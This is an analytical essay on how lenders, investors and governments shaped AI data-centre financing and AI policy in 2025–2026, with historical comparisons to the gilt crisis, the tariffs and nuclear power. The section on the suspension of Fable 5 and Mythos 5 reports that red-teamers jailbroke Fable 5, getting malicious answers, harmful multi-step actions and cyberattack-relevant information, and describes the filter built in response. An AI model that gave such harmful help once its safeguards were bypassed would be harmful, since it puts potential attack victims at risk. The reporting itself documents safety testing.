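Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion from shareholders and $8 billion of loans. If it rents the building to established businesses, the project will be worth $11 billion. If it builds for a single AI startup, the project will be worth $16 billion if the startup succeeds and $5 billion if it fails, with equal chances. Leaving out interest, the average results are:

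| Tenant | Total value | Shareholders' part | Lenders' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established businesses | $11 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| AI startup | $10.5 billion | $4 billion | $6.5 billion |

Shareholders prefer the startup, although the project is worth less on average, because lenders take most of the loss if it fails.

Lenders who know the plan before they lend can discourage it by charging more. To get back $8 billion on average from the startup project, they would have to demand $11 billion, since half the time they would collect only $5 billion. Shareholders could then expect just $2.5 billion, less than they would make from the established businesses, so they would choose the established businesses instead. Lenders who have already agreed a fixed rate can't raise it. Companies that constantly need new loans should therefore feel more pressure from lenders than companies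 that borrowed cheaply for 30 years.

### Reading default risk from a spread

A bond spread shows roughly how likely lenders think a default is:

**chance of default per year ≈ spread ÷ share of the loan lost in a default**

If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, a spread of 1.5 percentage points implies a default risk of 1.5 ÷ 0.6, or 2.5% a year. On a $100 loan, the extra interest of $1.50 a year equals the average loss from a 2.5% chance of losing $60.

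The same formula works for credit default swaps. In mid-October 2026 insuring $100 of Oracle's bonds cost a record $2.88 a year, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. The Culled Criterion's *The AI Boom Now Has Two Markets. Only One Is Flashing Red* gives higher prices for 30 November. The last column is based on lenders recovering 40% of their money after a default.

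| Borrower | Mid-October | 30 November | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $2.88 | $3.56 | 26% |
| SoftBank | $4.24 | $5.01 | 35% |
| CoreWeave | More than $10 | $13.14 | 71% |

These figures probably overstate the risk of default, because investors want to be paid for bearing risk as well as for the average loss. Banks that have lent to Oracle's projects may also buy swaps to protect themselves, which raises the price without any news about Oracle. The figures also depend on how much lenders expect to recover after a default. If CoreWeave's lenders expected to recover only 20%, its figure would fall to 59%. Changes in a borrower's spread are therefore more informative than its level.

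### How the build-out came to depend on debt

The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres mainly from their profits. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. They sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week around the start of November, bringing their total for the year to $296 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, citing Goldman Sachs research. That total equals 36% of their capital expenditure for 2026. Microsoft's sale of more than $25 billion was its first dollar bond since 2017, and came less than a day after Goldman predicted it would not need to borrow that quarter.

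Much of the borrowing does not appear as debt in the technology companies' accounts. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to build a data centre in Louisiana, with Blue Owl's funds owning 80% and Meta 20%. The company borrowed about $27 billion, and Meta will rent the building. Meta can end the lease after four years, but it has promised to compensate the investors if the building is then worth too little. The lenders therefore still depend largely on Meta for repayment.

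Oracle has relied on similar arrangements. Its promise to rent a data centre in New Mexico, known as Project Jupiter, helped the developers borrow about $18 billion from some 20 banks (Peck 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*). To keep its own borrowing and interest costs down, Oracle was also negotiating in October 2026 for outside investors to set up a company that would buy chips and lease them to it (董, *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债*). Chips lose value much faster than buildings. Some of these arrangements use short-term bank loans to finance leases of 15 to 19 years, so the borrowers will need new loans between 2028 and 2032.

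Some of the money comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds such as Apollo and Blackstone instead of banks or public bond sales. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing. The funds were charging these companies about the same interest rates as they charged other borrowers. The BIS economists concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much profit.

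Even Anthropic, which has plenty of cash, uses borrowed money indirectly. The chip designer Broadcom was arranging $60 billion of debt to pay for Anthropic's chips and more than $50 billion to pay for OpenAI's.

Two borrowers are particularly exposed. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. That quarter it had operating income of $207 million and interest costs of $846 million (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). SoftBank borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI, including a one-year loan of $40 billion in March 2026. Its shares fell 12.5% one day in June after a report that OpenAI might put off going public (AP, *Sinking AI stocks drag Wall Street toward just its 2nd losing week*). A listing would let SoftBank sell some of its stake, and would give OpenAI more cash for data centres.

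Lenders were not consistently strict during this period. In June 2026 the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion for a data centre that CoreWeave would use. It paid 7% interest, compared with 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). CoreWeave's business had not become much safer in six months, so lenders had probably become more optimistic.

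### The autumn 2026 sell-off

By September, buyers of highly rated bonds had become wary of AI companies but bid keenly for bonds from banks and industrial firms, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*. On 14 October CoreWeave's shares fell 15%, and its bonds maturing in 2032 traded at 77 cents on the dollar.

The largest fall in share prices came on 5 November, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Many of the winning candidates had promised to limit data centres and regulate AI more strictly. Goldman's economists thought federal rules were unlikely to change but state and local bans on construction could affect about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity.

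Share prices fell sharply again on 4 December. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to a report that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put more emphasis on OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Nvidia fell 7.81%. The price of insuring Oracle's bonds rose to a record $3.85 per $100, and the yield on its 2031 bonds reached 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. S&P Global rates Oracle's debt one notch above junk, and many funds may not buy junk bonds.

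Lenders drew much sharper distinctions than these headlines suggest. *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (The News International, 2026) reports a Reuters analysis of how far spreads on 110 bonds had widened in three months. The last column shows what each rise would add to the cost of a new $10 billion loan.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread | Extra interest a year on $10 billion |
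|---|---|---|
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 points | $118 million |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 points | $30 million |
| Large cloud companies | 0.18 points | $18 million |
| Oracle alone | 1.78 points | $178 million |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 points | $15 million |

For the four richest companies, an extra $15 million a year is too little to affect a decision. The crash also had little effect on borrowing costs for ordinary companies with good credit ratings, whose spreads rose by only 0.11 percentage points while the S&P 500 fell by nearly 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). Credit became scarce mainly for companies that needed future AI revenue to repay their debts.

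Investors were worried about profits, debt and politics. None of these reports blamed the sell-off on an AI accident or fear of a dangerous model.

### Whether anybody cut spending

CoreWeave is the clearest example of a borrower responding to its lenders. On 10 November its finance chief said that "at current yields" the parent company would not issue more unsecured debt (debt without collateral) through 2027. But CoreWeave planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than it had previously forecast. It expected about $9 billion in advance payments from customers and was arranging a loan backed by their contracts at 7% to 7.5%, about half of what its junk bonds paid. High yields changed where CoreWeave got its money, but not how much it built that year.

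Some other specialised cloud companies shelved bond sales in early November. Banks also asked for tougher terms even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). A company that shelves a bond sale may still build the data centre with other money, so the shelved sales are only weak evidence that construction fell.

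Local officials delayed Oracle's New Mexico data centre more than lenders did. The project was late because the state's land commissioner had rejected part of the plans, though Oracle insisted that it was still on schedule. In September 2026 Oracle warned the developer that it might delay its lease payments because of events beyond its control. Its bonds fell and the price of its default swaps rose.

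A borrower can sometimes easily replace a reluctant investor. In December 2025, Blue Owl decided not to finance a $10 billion data centre that Oracle planned in Michigan for OpenAI, after lenders reportedly asked for stricter terms. Oracle said the developer had chosen a different partner and the project would continue.

The threat of tighter credit can even speed up borrowing. Hyperscalers sold some bonds in the autumn to fund 2027 spending because they feared investors might be less willing to lend later. In early November, AI borrowers offered yields about 0.18 percentage points above those on their existing bonds to attract buyers, compared with less than 0.07 points for other companies. On a $25 billion sale, the full 0.18 points adds $45 million a year in interest, which Microsoft can easily afford.

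By early December, the sell-off had affected how AI companies borrowed much more than how much they built. Larger spending cuts could still come, because companies set their budgets months ahead and finish buildings they have started. Plans for 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of whether lenders limit spending.

### Meta in 2022

Meta's experience shows that such a response can be slow and limited. Its shares fell 26% on 3 February 2022. They fell another 25% on 27 October, after it forecast capital expenditure of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023. Investors disliked its spending on the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds, and doubted that its investment in AI would pay off quickly. On 24 October, the investor Brad Gerstner had published a letter asking Meta to cut a fifth of its staff and reduce its annual capital expenditure by at least $5 billion.

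Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022 and announced 10,000 more job cuts in March 2023. Its capital expenditure for 2023 was about $28 billion, $6 billion below the low end of the forecast. Shareholders could not have outvoted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, so the fall in the share price may have influenced him by reducing the value of employees' stock or his own fortune.

This is better evidence of influence than anything from autumn 2026, but the share price wasn't the only pressure on Meta. Its revenue fell slightly in 2022, and many other technology companies were laying off staff at the same time. Meta also kept paying for the metaverse, the project investors disliked most. The division responsible for it lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023.

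Three years later, investors had much less effect. Meta's shares fell 11% on 30 October 2025, after it said it would spend even more on AI. The same day, it sold $30 billion of bonds, after receiving about $125 billion in orders. Lenders were confident that such a profitable company would repay them, so they were less strict than its shareholders.

### What less borrowing would restrain

Lenders care whether a borrower can repay. Suppose two developers rent identical data centres at the same rent. One tests its models carefully, and the other releases models that help criminals attack hospitals. If courts don't make the reckless developer pay for the damage, its lenders have no reason to charge it more. Even if regulators shut that developer down, the owner of the data centre can rent the building to another developer, so the lenders may lose little. Only a disaster that stopped the use of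 AI everywhere would ruin the collateral.

Lenders may even charge a developer's suppliers more when the developer is cautious. A developer that holds back a model earns less in the meantime, which makes it harder to pay its suppliers. OpenAI's revenue stalled after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the news raised Oracle's borrowing costs, because Oracle depends on OpenAI's payments. The stall may have had other causes, such as a muted response to OpenAI's next model, but a delay that reduced a developer's sales would affect its suppliers' lenders in the same way.

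Scarcer credit would still slow AI development as a by-product, because companies would buy fewer chips. If hyperscalers borrowed an amount equal to 36% of their capital expenditure, then lost half of that funding and could not replace it, their capital expenditure would fall by 18%. The effect on the most dangerous models is harder to predict, because much of the computing power serves customers, and a developer short of it could cut that use first and keep training. If companies went bankrupt, stronger ones could buy their chips cheaply, as buyers did with fibre-optic networks after the telecoms crash of 2001.

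A developer that slows down because it lacks money might also be less careful than one that chooses to slow down. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and after cash flow fell, and dropped after cash flow improved. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and near misses, especially smaller ones. Managers under financial pressure may put off spending whose benefits are hard to see.

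AI developers could do the same. In September 2022, as its finances worsened, Meta disbanded a team of about two dozen people who studied the possible harms of its products, though it said the work would continue elsewhere. Safety research competes for chips even when money is plentiful. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but by 2024 former staff were complaining that the team had received much less. A developer that owed interest would have more reason to use those chips to serve customers, and to release its next model before testing was finished.

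### Whether lenders expect a rescue

Lenders have less reason to be careful if they think the government will repay them. Suppose a default is 2.5% likely each year and would cost lenders 60% of their money, so they charge a spread of 1.5 percentage points to cover the expected loss. If they expect the government to rescue them in 40% of defaults, a spread of 0.9 points is enough. The company then borrows more cheaply, and taxpayers carry part of the risk.

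On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a government "backstop" could help to pay for chips and data centres. She withdrew the word within hours. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other developers would replace any that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

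However, OpenAI had asked the White House for other help nine days before Friar spoke. Its letter proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and offering grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers of equipment needed for the build-out. This support would also lower the cost of building, though it is different from rescuing a failed developer.

Prices in 2026 suggest that lenders were not counting on a rescue. If they had been sure that the government would save Oracle, its default swaps would not have cost $3.85 per $100. Oracle's swap prices are weak evidence about OpenAI, though, and a government might behave differently in a general crisis than when one company fails. Steven Kohlenstein, a bond fund manager at T. Rowe Price, warned in October that risk was concentrating in a small group of companies that all depend on the same AI investment. If they failed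 together, as many banks nearly did in 2008, letting them go bankrupt could cause a recession, and a promise not to intervene would be much harder to keep.

A rescue could also give a government more control over the companies it saved. When the American government rescued the carmaker General Motors in 2009, it forced out the chief executive and demanded a new business plan. It could similarly make an AI developer accept safety rules in return for money, if it preferred safer models to faster ones.

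## Whether markets restrain governments' technology decisions

Governments can overrule AI developers, either to restrict AI or to reject restrictions. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and in September President Trump rejected a slowdown that the developers had asked for. Investors can't vote on such decisions, but they lend to governments, which also answer to voters who own shares. The clearest cases of a government giving way to investors involved taxes and trade.

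### Two governments that gave way

On 23 September 2022 Britain's finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts without saying how the government would pay for them. Investors sold British government bonds, known as gilts. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8% the day before to just over 5% on 28 September. A new 30-year gilt bought before the announcement lost about a fifth of its value in under a week.

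Pension funds made the fall in gilt prices worse. Many had used borrowed money to hold more gilts, and when prices dropped, their lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold gilts to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England promised to buy long-dated gilts, and 30-year yields fell by about a percentage point that day. Researchers at the Bank later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to forced selling, so investors' view of the budget itself explains only part of the rise in yields.

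The government retreated in steps. On 3 October it dropped a plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. On 14 October the prime minister, Liz Truss, dismissed Kwarteng and restored a rise in corporation tax, saying that parts of the budget "went further and faster than markets were expecting". Three days later the new finance minister, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the remaining cuts, and on 20 October Truss announced her resignation. She also faced a party rebellion and terrible polls, but her public admission that she had misjudged the markets is unusually good evidence that they influenced her decisions.

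Trump's tariffs are the other case. On 2 April 2025 he announced taxes of 10% to 50% on imports from nearly every country. The S&P 500 lost more than 10% over the next two trading days, but he kept the tariffs. Then investors also began selling US government bonds, which they normally buy when shares crash. The ten-year yield rose from about 4% on 4 April to about 4.5% early on 9 April. That afternoon Trump paused the higher tariffs for 90 days for most countries, though he raised them on China. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day.

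Officials gave different reasons for the tariff pause. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump had planned it all along and that more than 75 countries had asked to negotiate. Trump told reporters that people were getting "yippy" and that he had been watching the bond market. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the next day that the bond market had added some urgency. Trump's account is more believable than Bessent's because it makes Trump look weaker.

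In both cases the government bore the cost within days and could undo the measure with a single announcement. Decisions about technology rarely work like that. If a government lets a company release a dangerous model, the harm may come much later and fall on people who don't lend to governments. Investors also disliked the tax cuts and the tariffs because they expected to lose money. With AI, they may expect to lose more if a government intervenes than if it doesn't.

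### Nuclear reactors that investors would not pay for

Governments and companies have argued since the 1950s about who should bear the risks of nuclear power, and investors have sometimes stopped them from building plants.

In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of public utilities in Washington State, set out to build five nuclear plants. The expected cost rose from about $4 billion to nearly $24 billion by 1981. The consortium abandoned the fourth and fifth plants in January 1982, after selling $2.25 billion in bonds to fund them. The utilities had promised to repay those bonds even if the plants never produced electricity. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the local utilities had lacked the authority to make that promise, and in July the consortium defaulted, which was the largest American municipal bond default until then.

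This was a form of restraint, but it came late. Investors kept buying the bonds for years as costs climbed, because the utilities' promise seemed to protect them. They worried about costs and had little reason to consider the risk of radiation. The consortium finished only one of the five plants.

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity in the region, guaranteed most of the debt for the first three plants. The consortium never finished two of them, but holders of the guaranteed bonds were still paid, and Bonneville's customers covered the cost through their electricity bills. Because of the guarantee, these investors had little reason to ask whether the plants were worth building.

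In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government planned to sell the state electricity industry, including its nuclear stations. Preparing for the sale meant estimating costs that the state owner had never had to show investors, such as dismantling old reactors and dealing with spent fuel. Investors would not take on these costs. The government withdrew the oldest stations from the sale in July 1989 and the rest on 9 November. It also shelved three planned reactors but continued building one at Sizewell.

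A state-owned company continued to run the existing stations and received a subsidy from a levy on electricity bills. So investors stopped several new reactors but closed none of these stations. In 1996 the government was able to sell the newer stations as a company called British Energy. Electricity prices then fell, and in 2002 the company had to ask the government for an emergency loan.

The United States dealt with investors' reluctance by limiting what they could lose. In the 1950s insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, and manufacturers were unwilling to build without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped combined liability for an accident at $560 million. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. The industry and its insurers would have paid less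 than 1% of that and taxpayers another 7%, leaving victims without compensation for the rest unless Congress voted them more.

Reactor owners now fund about $16 billion of accident cover themselves, through insurance and a promise to contribute after an accident at any plant. The law still caps liability, and economists disagree about what the cap is worth. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that it saved each reactor about $600,000 a year, less than 1% of the cost of its electricity. Other estimates are many times higher, since any figure depends on guesses about very rare accidents. Even if the cap is worth little to a running reactor, private companies probably would not have entered the business without it.

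AI developers have no such cap on their liability, and Bessent has ruled one out. In September 2026 he said the government would not become a "liability shield" for the labs, and he accused them of asking for one while warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Amodei had asked for, among other things, an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Such a waiver would not reduce what a developer owes its victims.

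If the government keeps to this, shareholders in AI companies will still bear any damages courts award, up to the value of the company. But Congress acted in 1957 after insurers had refused to cover the largest risks. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies too, which gives developers that can't buy insurance a reason to ask again.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models with the same underlying abilities, in early June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was meant for a limited group and lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos through Anthropic's invitation-only security programme, according to Fortune (2026).

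Within days, two groups had found jailbreaks, or ways around Fable 5's safeguards. A researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote on 9 June that his team had made the model give malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, it sometimes carried out several harmful steps in a row. Amazon's researchers also used Fable 5 to get information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Bessent and other officials about this, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

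David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said the White House had asked Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos, including people in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell users apart by nationality, so late that evening it switched both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

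American export controls had mostly covered goods such as chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of these controls to block foreigners' access to AI models.

Anthropic said the order rested on a misunderstanding. It called the jailbreak narrow and the risk minor, and said that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same weakness. It argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everybody. European politicians complained that Washington had cut off hospitals and companies overnight. SiliconANGLE said the timing could be disastrous for Anthropic, which had just filed to go public.

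Investors hardly reacted. *AI's TACO Trade*, an essay the political economist Andy Hall wrote for Free Systems the following week, collects the prices of various bets on the outcome.

| What people traded | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shares in Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon | Rose in the first full session after the order, as did the wider market |
| A contract tracking Anthropic's value, on the Hyperliquid exchange | Fell about 3.7% |
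| Bets that Fable 5 would return before 1 July, on the prediction market Kalshi | Implied a chance of about 58% in mid-June |
| Bets that it would return by 10 July | Implied about 74% |
| Bets that a lab would announce human-level general AI by 1 April 2027 | Implied chance fell by about 5 points |

Anthropic's most recent valuation was $965 billion, so a 3.7% fall would equal about $36 billion. That isn't trivial, but few people trade the contract, which makes its price hard to interpret. The shares are even harder to interpret, because investors were also welcoming a deal between the United States and Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

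The government first relaxed the order in late June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. The suspension had lasted a little under three weeks.

By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre helped check the filter. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

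Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test later models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had spent the time making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

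### Whether investors expected a retreat

Hall attributes the market's calm after the Fable order to investors not believing that Trump would really slow AI down. The explanation builds on the "TACO trade", short for "Trump always chickens out", a term traders began using after the tariff pause. They bought shares after one of Trump's announcements caused a fall, expecting him to reverse it. In the second-order version Hall describes, investors are so confident of a reversal that they don't sell in the first place.

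Hall also argues that AI has become so important to share prices and growth that any government that slows it risks a crash. Hall expects this risk to deter regulation under Democrats as well as Republicans, and to deter it more as the economy depends more on AI.

Hall admits that nobody can prove a second-order TACO trade. A deeper problem is that the theory that markets restrain the president needs some test other than price movements, because it fits whether or not prices fall. Its supporters can say that markets restrained him if prices fall and he retreats, or that investors foresaw the retreat if prices don't fall.

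One test would be a restriction that investors expected to last. If they stayed calm about that too, they were not calm in June because they expected Trump to back down. Another would be a president who kept a restriction in place while AI shares fell sharply because of it. A finer test would compare prices hour by hour. Anthropic's contract, and perhaps its partners' shares, should have dropped whenever the odds of an early return fell.

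The published prices allow a rough version of the last test. If a suspension ending by 10 July would have cost Anthropic nothing, and the 26% chance of a longer one explains the whole 3.7% fall, then traders expected a longer suspension to cost the company about 14% of its value (3.7 ÷ 0.26). If a short suspension would also have cost something, the figure is lower. So these traders don't seem to have regarded even a long suspension as a disaster that Trump would have to prevent. But the two numbers come from different, thinly traded markets, so this is weak evidence.

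A more mundane explanation for the calm in listed shares is that Anthropic is a small part of what Amazon or Alphabet is worth, so a 3.7% fall in its value wouldn't noticeably move their share prices on an ordinary day, let alone during a rally over Iran. Hall himself mentions that customers might have moved to OpenAI, leaving total spending on chips and data centres the same.

It is less likely that investors are indifferent to regulation in general. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Shen (2025) studied how American companies' shares performed after President Biden's executive order on AI safety of 30 October 2023. Shen ranked the companies by how much of their conference calls with analysts concerned AI. Over the ten trading days after the order, shares in the fifth of companies that talked about AI most did 1.84% worse than shares in the fifth that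 talked about it least, after adjusting for the market. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (t = −2.49), but it shrank when Shen left out the largest companies.

This was a single event in the middle of an earnings season, so other news could have contributed. But Biden's mild order, mostly about reporting and testing, seems to have moved prices, while Trump's outright ban on the most capable public model barely did. That gives Hall some support. Investors may have expected Biden's rules to last and Trump's to disappear.

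But investors could have expected the ban to disappear because Anthropic would fix the problem, and the way it ended fits that explanation better. Trump paused the tariffs after a crash, but there was no crash in June, so the market did not force anyone to act. The government first let vetted American organisations have Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, and only then let the public have Fable 5 with a new filter. A government worried about foreign attackers would plausibly choose that order. If it had been worried about share prices, it could have lifted everything at once.

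The government also obtained concessions from Anthropic. Before the order, according to Sacks, Amodei had refused to patch Fable 5. Afterwards Anthropic patched it and accepted testing of future models. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, likewise reports that the reversal followed stronger safeguards and wider cooperation.

There are reasons to doubt part of the official version. Anthropic still maintained that Amazon's technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and if so, the new filter removed very little danger. Both sides could present the filter as a success, and neither had an interest in calling the order a mistake. Complaints from allies and from companies that had lost the models may also have sped up the resolution. Officials could have privately considered the markets too, but no public evidence shows it, whereas in 2025 Trump himself cited the markets as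 a reason.

Investors may have mattered more to Anthropic's decisions than to the government's. The company was preparing to sell shares, and Bove notes that open hostility with the government, or the risk of the government switching off its models again, could have spoiled the sale. If that is why Anthropic gave way, the prospect of public investors led it to accept outside testing that it might otherwise have resisted. But Anthropic kept fighting its separate dispute with the Pentagon, which suggests that the need to please investors had limits.

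Amazon gave the government the evidence behind the order, even though it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and its main cloud partner. Share prices played no part in this. Amazon also builds competing models, so its motives are uncertain.

### Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown

Three months later, the developers asked for restraint and the president refused. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay came out, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising things he said wouldn't happen. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

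Chip shares fell the day after Trump gave his answer, so the fall can't have caused it, though fear of a fall might have. He had watched markets closely during the tariff episode, and it was easy to predict that a slowdown would hurt chipmakers.

His record suggests he didn't need that motive. On 10 September, two days before the essay, he had dismissed the fear of extinction, as Stanciuc noted. On 31 August he had argued that a community would refuse data centres only if it wanted to end up "backwards and poor", according to ABC7 New York's *Let Data Reign* (2026). His position was the same before the slowdown call, after it and after the fall in share prices, so it can't have been a response to these events. It may have come from a long-standing belief that AI makes the country rich.

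Trump talked more about money on Monday. In a series of posts, he called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and fears about AI a hoax. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. This argument about profits is close to what Hall predicted. But on Sunday, before anyone had lost money, Trump had given China as his reason.

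Competition with China and concern for the markets would also lead to the same decision, which makes the two motives hard to separate. A president who cares only about beating China wants American developers to go as fast as possible, and so does one who cares only about the Nasdaq. If China agreed to slow down too, the first president should accept a joint slowdown, while the second would still worry about chip shares. Trump was due to meet President Xi later that month.

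Other officials gave different reasons for doing little. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted some safety measures but worried about losing the country's lead over China. Sacks told the developers that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Bessent similarly said that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". According to Wallstreetcn, Hassett told an interviewer on 15 September that private companies were better placed than the government to deal with AI's risks. Investors were reassessing AI shares at the time, but there is no sign that he cited them.

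This leaves the decision with companies that had just said they could not easily slow down alone, and assumes that their shareholders would let them slow down. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the opposition Democrats in the House, wanted Congress to act at once despite the prospect of lower share prices.

Share prices are a poor guide to the danger of AI. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), Yglesias remarked that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, telling him to buy Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, which is good for AI shares even if it also puts everyone in danger. A government would therefore be wrong to take a rising Nasdaq as evidence that AI is safe.

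### How much governments depend on AI-driven growth

Hall's political argument holds only if the economy depends on AI, and estimates of that dependence vary widely. He cites official figures for the first quarter of 2026, when the American economy grew at an annualised 1.6%. Spending on information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.49 percentage points of that, or 93%. The bank ING attributed roughly a third of growth in 2026 to AI investment, according to ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026).

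Part of the difference comes from definitions. Hall's categories include all software and research, much of which has nothing to do with AI. The United States also imports a large part of its chips and servers, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. A $10 billion order of servers made in Taiwan raises American investment by $10 billion but doesn't raise GDP. So 93% is far too high an estimate of what the country would lose if AI spending stopped growing.

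Less AI spending would also free workers, electricity and money, which Yglesias argues would be used elsewhere. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, thought in November that a pullback could slow American growth but probably wouldn't cause a recession if demand for AI services held up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*. It noted that data centres take years to build and technology companies employ relatively few people. It expected more damage to economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea.

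The stock market is more exposed to AI than the economy is. Hall reports that AI and technology companies produced 53% of the S&P 500's gains in 2025, and that the ten largest AI, cloud and chip companies make up about 38% of the index. Politicians may care about this exposure even if economists tell them a crash would be manageable, because millions of Americans have their pensions in index funds and an election can come before the economy has adjusted.

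Officials don't necessarily act on that fear. In June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, Bessent argued on television that AI would let the economy grow faster without inflation, as productivity gains had in the 1990s (Richmond, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Says U.S. Can Achieve 3% GDP Growth*). The government was restricting the leading model while counting on AI for growth. It evidently didn't think one company's lost sales threatened that growth.

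Ruberry (2026) reports in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* that in October, with AI shares already falling, Bessent rejected the idea that the boom could endanger the whole economy. If he meant it, he would have little reason to let share prices dictate AI policy. But treasury secretaries usually try to sound calm during a sell-off, so the remark is weak evidence of what he would do in a worse one.

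The sell-off after the Democrats won the midterm elections, many of them on promises to regulate AI, supports Hall's assumption that investors sell when they expect restrictions to last. It doesn't yet support his prediction that the new majority will back down, because its members don't take their seats until January 2027.

### Growth as a reason for AI rules and chip exports

US officials openly cite growth when they argue against AI rules. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, the White House said the order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that could stifle innovation. In November 2025 Trump complained that state regulation was threatening an engine of American growth, and the following month he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

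Sacks went further that November. He cited a report that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, and wrote that a reversal would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". No official has come closer to stating Hall's argument, but Sacks was writing about AI investment in general, not a particular safety rule.

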